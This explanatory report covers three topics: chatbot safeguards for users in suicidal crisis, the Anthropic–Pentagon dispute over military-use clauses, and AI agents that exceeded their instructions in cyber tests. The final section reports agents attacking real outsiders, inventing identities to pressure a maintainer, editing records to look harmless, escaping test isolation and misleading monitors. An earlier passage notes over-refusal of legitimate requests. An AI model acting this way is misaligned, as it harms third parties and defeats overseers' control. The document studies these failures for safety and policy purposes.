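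The automated grader may pass too many replies. By its count, failures on psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%. The clinicians found a reduction of only 39%, even though they were comparing the update with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had described as worse than the first GPT-5 in mental health emergencies. The figures come from different sets of conversations, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The clinicians also agreed with one another on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

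These tests measure whether the model follows OpenAI's standard, which is part of what the Raines dispute. A model could score 100% by warmly continuing a conversation that it should have handed to a person. OpenAI designed all the tests and recruited the clinicians, so the results are also not independent.

A later case raises doubts about how far the problem has been solved. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son expressed suicidal thoughts that March, about five months after OpenAI reported its improvements. No court has tested the allegation, and one case can't establish a failure rate.

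### The remedies and the evidence for them

**Crisis lines.** ChatGPT refers American users who express suicidal intent to the 988 hotline and British users to Samaritans. There is little reason not to give a referral, since it is easy to give and invades nobody's privacy, but it only helps if the user acts on it. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT urged Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, his case shows that repeating the advice is not enough. OpenAI's published scores measure whether the model responded properly and don't track whether users called a hotline.

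According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which it says apply its rules more consistently. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can consult them in a later chat when there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time.

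These notes are the remedy that best fits the problem, because they let the chatbot connect the question about the dog with what the user wrote in March. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. The company did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, which is a concern because a mistaken note about someone's state of mind can affect later chats.

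After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects signs that the teenager may be in distress. An alert brings in someone who can check on the teenager in person, which a chatbot can't do. But it only works if the family has linked its accounts, and a teenager who wants privacy can open another account. The parents who set up the controls may also be the ones who were already paying close attention. OpenAI has considered letting users choose a trusted contact instead, which would help adults, as well as teenagers who can't safely confide in a parent.

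**Age prediction.** Many teenagers give a false age or none. OpenAI therefore estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how they use it. It applies stricter rules if it estimates that the user is a minor or can't tell, and adults wrongly placed under those rules can prove their age. To assess the system's accuracy, parents and regulators would need to know how many teenagers it misses and how many adults it wrongly restricts.

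Even with perfect age prediction, protections for minors would miss many of the people at risk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the five people whose deaths were at issue in the first eight suits as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Such protections could have reached at most two of them.

**Limits on companion chatbots.** A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. This removes the product most clearly designed for attachment, but teenagers can switch to a general chatbot. Adam Raine's parents say the general chatbot he first used for homework became his confidant.

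### California's SB 243 and the federal bills

California has written several of these remedies into a law on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements are:

- Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- They must have, and publish, a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services.
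- If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material.
- From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so the law has more force than a promise in a company's blog post. The three-hour reminder is mild, but it is one of the few legal rules that address the length of a conversation rather than its content.

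The law's duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, so a company that avoids learning its users' ages has fewer duties. The annual reports will count referrals, which is little evidence of whether they helped. The law's definition may also be hard to apply. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT does both, often for the same person.

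Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said the bill could unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. He was probably right about the effect, since no developer can yet rule out a harmful reply over thousands of messages.

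Three bills introduced in Congress in the autumn of 2025 would go further than SB 243 in different ways. The GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and create criminal penalties for chatbots that encourage suicide. The CHAT Act, from Senator Jon Husted, would allow minors to use companion chatbots with a parent's consent and require the company to tell the parent immediately if the child expressed suicidal thoughts. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would classify AI systems as products. For federal claims, this would settle whether a chatbot is a product, which OpenAI and the families are disputing in San Francisco.

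The first two bills are mainly about minors, although the GUARD Act's penalties for encouraging suicide would apply whatever the user's age. The AI LEAD Act would help the families of both adults and children. But a liability law works mostly after someone has been hurt, and a company would still have to guess what design a jury would consider safe.

### Privacy, free speech and people who need to talk

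To notice harm that builds over weeks, a provider has to keep and analyse some of the most private things people write. A safety summary is in effect a machine-written note about someone's mental health, but it isn't covered by a clinician's duty of confidentiality. Age verification intrudes on all users, since adults have to prove that they are not children. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, although it may refer imminent threats to other people.

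That policy is defensible. An unexpected visit from armed officers can make a crisis worse, and a false alert to a violent parent could endanger a child. But a company can respect privacy and still act after hundreds of flags. A trained reviewer could look at the few accounts with a steep and lasting rise in warning signs, then contact the user or a person the user had chosen. If the threshold were low, false positives would still outnumber real emergencies, so the first step should do little harm when the alarm is false.

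The free-speech objection is strongest against rules that ban a subject. A law that stopped chatbots from discussing suicide with teenagers would also block questions about *Romeo and Juliet* or a friend's suicide. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and a court might well strike down a broad ban on chatbot conversations too. However, chatbot output may not count as protected speech. The judge in the Character.AI case declined to hold that it did at that early stage of the case. Rules about design, such as break reminders or a duty to act on repeated warnings, are probably easier to defend because they don't ban any subject.

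The hardest objection to a stricter chatbot is that it would turn away people in distress. If ChatGPT ended every conversation that showed explicit signs of suicidal intent, it would cut off more than a million people a week by OpenAI's estimate, and some of them have nobody else to talk to late at night. A person who has just admitted to wanting to die may experience a refusal as another rejection. Outright refusal, the rule the Raines prefer, is therefore not obviously safer than the rule that replaced it.

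A chatbot can refuse to give a user in distress dangerous information and still keep talking with them, and OpenAI now trains its models to do roughly that. The remaining dispute is how long a chatbot should continue such a conversation before a human joins it. OpenAI could help answer this by asking consenting users how they fared in the following weeks and letting outside researchers study the results.

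## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

In early 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a risk to national security because the company refused to give up two contract clauses restricting military use of its models. Such clauses are a provider's main guardrail when a military runs its model on a classified network, because the provider may see nothing of that use, although it can read everything users write to its public chatbot.

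### The two exceptions and the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms of use for the department were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

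In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for each exception. He objects to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, because he considers current models too unreliable. He accepts partly autonomous weapons and thinks fully autonomous ones may eventually prove critical to national defence.

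Amodei's objection to domestic mass surveillance would apply even to a perfectly reliable model. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once. Amodei says such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

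In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

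Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first would treat Claude as a danger and the second as essential. On 26 February, he refused to remove the restrictions.

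The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

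### What a contract can enforce on a classified network

Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, than over the public version.

| | Public Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Anthropic's view of requests | Can keep and review them | None |
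| Switching the model off | Anthropic can do it at once | Anthropic can't do it |
| Terms of use | Full list of forbidden uses | Shorter list, including the two exceptions |

Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, called the terms of use for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors and can't change it afterwards. To provide an update, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

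After delivery, the model keeps the behavior Anthropic trained into it, which could include a tendency to refuse some tasks. But training is a poor way to enforce these two exceptions. A request to match a list of phone locations with a list of names could be part of a lawful hunt for a foreign spy or one step in monitoring a whole city. Telling these apart would require knowing why the official wanted the match and how many others had asked for similar ones. Training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

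The contract therefore depends mainly on the Pentagon's willingness to obey it. This offers some protection, since military lawyers read contracts and many officials would hesitate to break one. Anthropic could also refuse to supply its next model, a serious penalty when models go out of date within months. But it would first have to learn of the violation, and the evidence would probably be classified.

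A provider might learn from a contractor how its model is being used. Before the designation, an Anthropic executive apparently asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation. Michael's memorandum cited this as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it. If asking such a question counts as hostility, a provider can hardly check whether its customer is keeping to the contract.

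### Maven and the Minab strike

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The American military used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude at the time, to help select targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

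Press reports citing US officials attribute the error to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Nobody has publicly established that Claude contributed to the error.

According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. His answer is consistent with what Lin later found about how much Anthropic can see of Pentagon systems. It also means the company could not investigate a possible failure of its product in one of the deadliest incidents linked to AI.

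If Claude did help select the school, this probably would not have broken the contract. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely, which excludes any system in which a person approves each strike. The clause sets no minimum review time, so an officer can satisfy it by glancing at a list for a few seconds before approving it, without checking whether a building is still a barracks. At 1,000 targets a day, the military hits one every 86 seconds on average, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many officers can work at once.

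A stricter clause could have required a certain amount of human review, or a recent check of the intelligence behind each target. Anthropic would have had no way to verify either, and the Pentagon would have had a better argument that the company was trying to run its operations.

### Two laws, two courts and opposite rulings

As Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, Hegseth made two designations under different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

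| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged measures | Designation under a military procurement law, and the public orders by Trump and Hegseth | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

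Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the procurement law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires a danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

The government's explanation changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from future updates, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it did not trust the company. Lin contrasted this distrust with the government's talks with Anthropic in April about using the company's Mythos model for sensitive work.

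The Washington judges were more sympathetic to the Pentagon. At a hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026). Katsas and Rao formed the majority in September, and Henderson dissented.

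Katsas's central point in the majority opinion was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks that the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

This fear has some technical basis. Tests of a new model can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, so a customer has to place some trust in whoever trained it. But this is true of every AI supplier, and Anthropic had stated its objections openly for months, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. Katsas's reasoning could also affect refusal training more generally. If the customer and the developer disagree about which tasks the contract allows, an official could describe an ordinary refusal as a security risk.

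The two rulings can both stand because they concern different measures. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of work done for the department. It cannot stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business, and other agencies cannot carry out Trump's ban. The Justice Department had already backed away from Hegseth's announcement. It told the California court that the designation at issue there did not cover contractors' other work, or even their use of Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

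Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the other case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

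A court victory would not bring the Pentagon's work back to Anthropic, however. The Pentagon's technology chief said in September that 90% of its classified AI work had already left the company (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The department expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose its suppliers.

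### The terms other developers accepted

When Anthropic refused the ultimatum, it was the only one of the Pentagon's four main AI suppliers not providing its models to a new internal military network. The others were Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" in every AI contract, so those suppliers had presumably accepted that term or were about to.

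OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff that leaked the following week. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologised for the tone of the message and said it did not reflect his considered views. A technical layer could in principle do more than Anthropic's clauses, because it can block a request without anyone having to discover a violation. How much it constrains use depends on who can switch it off and whether it is allowed to block lawful requests.

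A contract that permits any lawful use is still limited by the Constitution, statutes and the laws of war. But Congress or the courts can loosen those limits without the supplier's agreement. Such a contract also permits whatever the law has not yet addressed, such as using AI to combine purchased records.

Anthropic's refusal therefore restricted the use of Claude much more than it restricted the Pentagon. A government can turn to the supplier with the loosest terms, much as an attacker looks for the weakest filters. Contract clauses would limit a state only if every capable supplier insisted on them, or if one that did was so far ahead that the state needed it.

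### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a programme, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. A company with different views from Anthropic's might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander would have to know which model each tool used and what that model's maker prohibited.

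Another worry is that seeking exceptions could delay military action. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. An air-defence crew facing a hundred incoming drones could not wait for a company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But a company that can grant exceptions during a battle has some say in how soldiers fight it, whether or not it intended to.

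Anthropic's best argument is that it was declining to sell something, not giving the military orders. An engine maker may refuse to certify an engine for a flight it thinks is unsafe, and the air force can then buy another engine. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the government, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. A developer also knows things about its model's failures that a general does not. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

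The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, keeping the clauses would have had little practical effect on it. But the next secretary could have different intentions, which is a reason for Anthropic to want the promise in writing and for the Pentagon to withhold it.

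The two arguments are compatible as long as the government can buy elsewhere, because it can then decide what its forces may lawfully do while each company decides what to sell. The Pentagon's argument gets stronger as the number of capable suppliers falls, since a sole supplier's refusal would amount to a veto. In 2026 the Pentagon had other suppliers and moved most of its classified work to them in about six months. Its argument is also a much better justification for changing suppliers than for punishing one.

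Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon is well placed to settle what the law should allow. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress name certain high-risk government uses of AI and prohibit them by default. To lift the prohibition for a particular system, the president would have to submit a detailed plan, including the system's guardrails, and get Congress's approval. The prohibition would bind the government whichever company's model it used, and Congress, unlike a supplier, can demand classified information. But the process would be slow, and a president who wanted to avoid a vote might argue that a new system fell outside the named uses.

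### Limits on the power to punish

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that policymakers have moved quickly to restrict the leading AI companies but left few clear limits on the government's own power to sanction them. He thinks this endangers constitutionally protected speech, and that guardrails on government are as urgent as guardrails on AI. Cato had already supported Anthropic in court, alongside civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

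The Anthropic case gives his argument considerable support. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood. The government prepared its factual justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The June order that took Fable 5 off the market relied on export controls, a different power.

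The procurement law does limit the secretary, who must consider less intrusive measures first, and Lin enforced that requirement. But the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation in April, partly because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

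Congress could require the government to give notice, publish its reasons and let the company respond before imposing any such penalty, except in a real emergency. The government could still stop buying from a company it distrusts. Without some such protection, a developer with large government contracts has a reason to drop any guardrail that officials dislike, or never to propose it.

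## AI agents that acted outside their instructions

Filters and contract clauses are mostly meant to restrict people who want to misuse a model. In July 2026, AI agents in a British government test tried to deceive and attack strangers, although nobody had asked them to. Several developers disclosed similar incidents within weeks.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on simulated computer networks. In one test, an agent working alone had to retrieve a protected piece of data, which took many steps. The institute ran the task 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

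On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July and gone unnoticed for about three days.

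A full review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most came from a single Mythos 5 agent, which invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, though it wrote that several cases came close to causing harm.

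The agents reached outsiders through internet access that the institute had given them, and nobody had told them which uses were allowed. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed to succeed. The institute had not thought it needed to forbid such attacks, because developers train their models to behave well.

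UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designs them, and it was ready to resume most of the paused tests (UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had said that detection after an incident "will not be enough" on its own (Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

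### The October inquiry into Mythos 5

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" who were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether clearer information would stop the attack, as it should if the model had made an honest mistake.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the last summary from before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue. A simulator supplied the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

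With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but with all 16 it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers have such files too. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Every invalid reason the researchers found supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they had no access to the training data to check. Anthropic, which had access, found some biased reasoning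 during training but no increase as training went on, so the cause remains uncertain.

These results show that developers cannot rely on giving a model the facts to prevent an attack, because Mythos 5 had them and attacked anyway. Asking a model what it considers harmful is also a poor test of what it will do. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, frequently attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would hurt someone. The gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

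### Incidents at the developers

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity tests built by one outside company, Irregular. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the access as unintentional, and The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* attributes it to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

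In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real. Its decision to stop was partly luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

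In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment in September, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty setup.

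OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym. According to Paubox, an email security company, OpenAI ran the test in an isolated research environment with some guardrails reduced, but the models found a way onto the internet and identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

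Meta disclosed in August that an outside company's cyber test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model had been misconfigured, and the model reportedly hacked another company. Google said in September that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the problem extends beyond one developer.

The incidents at Anthropic and the British institute all happened in tests where someone had told the model to attack something and had removed its cyber filters. They are therefore weak evidence of how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary work, where Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely.

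### Why filters against misuse are not enough

In the British test, the institute had the right to request an attack on its own simulated network, but the agent chose another target. An action that is correct against the simulated network can be a crime against a stranger, so a filter that checks only the subject of an action cannot distinguish the two. It would also have to check which systems the agent was allowed to touch.

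Filters can still stop an agent's unsanctioned action if they would block that action for anyone. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. Another set of classifiers, which blocks dangerous actions by agents in products such as Claude Code, would have blocked two of the three. But a filter that blocks every attack also blocks legitimate security tests, so testers switch it off, and vetted customers of Mythos 5 work with fewer guardrails.

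Many departures from a task have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model, used inside the company, that found many stuck programs on a machine. It issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop, including working ones, but the command timed out before it took effect. A filter for cyberattacks would be unlikely to block such a command, because system administrators sometimes use it too.

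Developers can instead have a second model read an agent's reasoning and look for sabotage or recklessness. Anthropic tried this on its incidents and found that the monitor would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor, like the agent, to treat the environment as simulated.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether it would behave as Mythos 5 had. This time another language model simulated the whole environment, including the internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra completed an attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests.

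Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results for eight models on 100 scenarios of this kind. Each scenario began with a message describing failed attempts at the task, which put the agent under pressure from the start to try something else. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

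| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
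| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. A model that holds back because an attack looks too difficult may go ahead when the attack becomes easier or the model becomes more capable.

UK AISI ran Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that these classifiers are designed to block unsanctioned activity, so removing them let the institute measure what the model attempts when nothing blocks it. The 29.2% rate is therefore not an estimate for the product OpenAI sells. If the classifiers stopped 95% of these attacks, the rate would fall to about 1.5%. They might do better, because an attack takes many steps and they could block it at any of them.

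But the result without classifiers still matters, most directly for people who use the model with those filters reduced, such as testers, some vetted customers and perhaps the developer's own staff. It also indicates how much the classifiers have to stop when everyone else uses the model. OpenAI rates Astra at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws without guidance at each step, given the right tools and access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections for this reason. If those protections fail, a model this capable could do a lot of damage in a single run.

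Simulation is a bigger problem for the test than the missing classifiers. In 89% of runs in the later study, Astra's reasoning correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because nobody could get hurt. The test also responded unrealistically when Astra asked for permission, as it often did. A human supervisor could have refused, but an automated message told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval.

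In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when the institute told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Every customer should write such an instruction, since it takes almost no effort, but a failure rate of 8% is far too high for it to be the only guardrail.

### Monitoring actions instead of text

A guardrail that does not depend on the model's judgement would be more reliable. Amer and colleagues prove that no filter on text can enforce certain policies perfectly, but that a monitor on actions sometimes can.

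In the theorem, an agent takes actions from a fixed, finite list, such as opening a file or sending a message, and a run is a sequence of these actions. A policy is a set of forbidden sequences. Once a sequence is forbidden, every continuation of it is forbidden too, because the agent can't undo the violation. A monitor sees each action just before it happens and either allows it or stops the agent. An exact monitor stops the agent just before the first action that would make the run forbidden, and never stops it otherwise. The theorem is that an exact monitor exists if and only if some program can decide, for any finite sequence, whether the policy forbids it.

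If a program can decide whether the policy forbids a sequence of actions, the monitor can run it on everything the agent has done so far plus the next action. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can decide whether the policy forbids a sequence by feeding the monitor one action at a time and checking whether it rejects any of them.

A ban on named actions always meets the condition, since a program only has to check whether a banned name appears. The monitor can block "erase the disk" when it comes up as the next action, whereas a text filter would have to predict from a program's code whether the program will ever erase a disk.

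Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a fault in one of its programs and permits five actions:

- read a file in the project's folder
- write a file in that folder
- run the project's tests
- fetch a component from the company's own approved collection
- submit the finished repair to a named colleague

A company gives a coding agent a list of allowed actions, and a monitor blocks everything else. The agent reads the code, writes a repair and runs the tests, which fail. It then tries to contact an outside website where somebody may have posted a solution, and the monitor stops it because contacting a website is not on the list. The monitor checks only the action, so it would stop the agent even if the agent had concluded that the website was simulated. The company could also require the agent to run the tests before submitting anything. The monitor could enforce that rule exactly too,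 because a program can easily check the order of two actions.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and the agent in this example could violate some of them. One is that the monitor checks every action, but "run the project's tests" executes code that the agent may have just written. If the monitor checks only the agent's direct commands, that code could contact the website. The company therefore has to block outside connections at the machine's network boundary, whichever program makes them.

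The monitor must also be able to stop the actions it detects. Anthropic's tests did not meet this requirement because the isolation described in the prompts did not exist. OpenAI had an isolated environment, but its models found a way out. The theorem does not help with building a sandbox without flaws.

The list must also be correct. The British institute permitted internet access in general, so a monitor that perfectly enforced the institute's rules would have allowed the attack on the software project.

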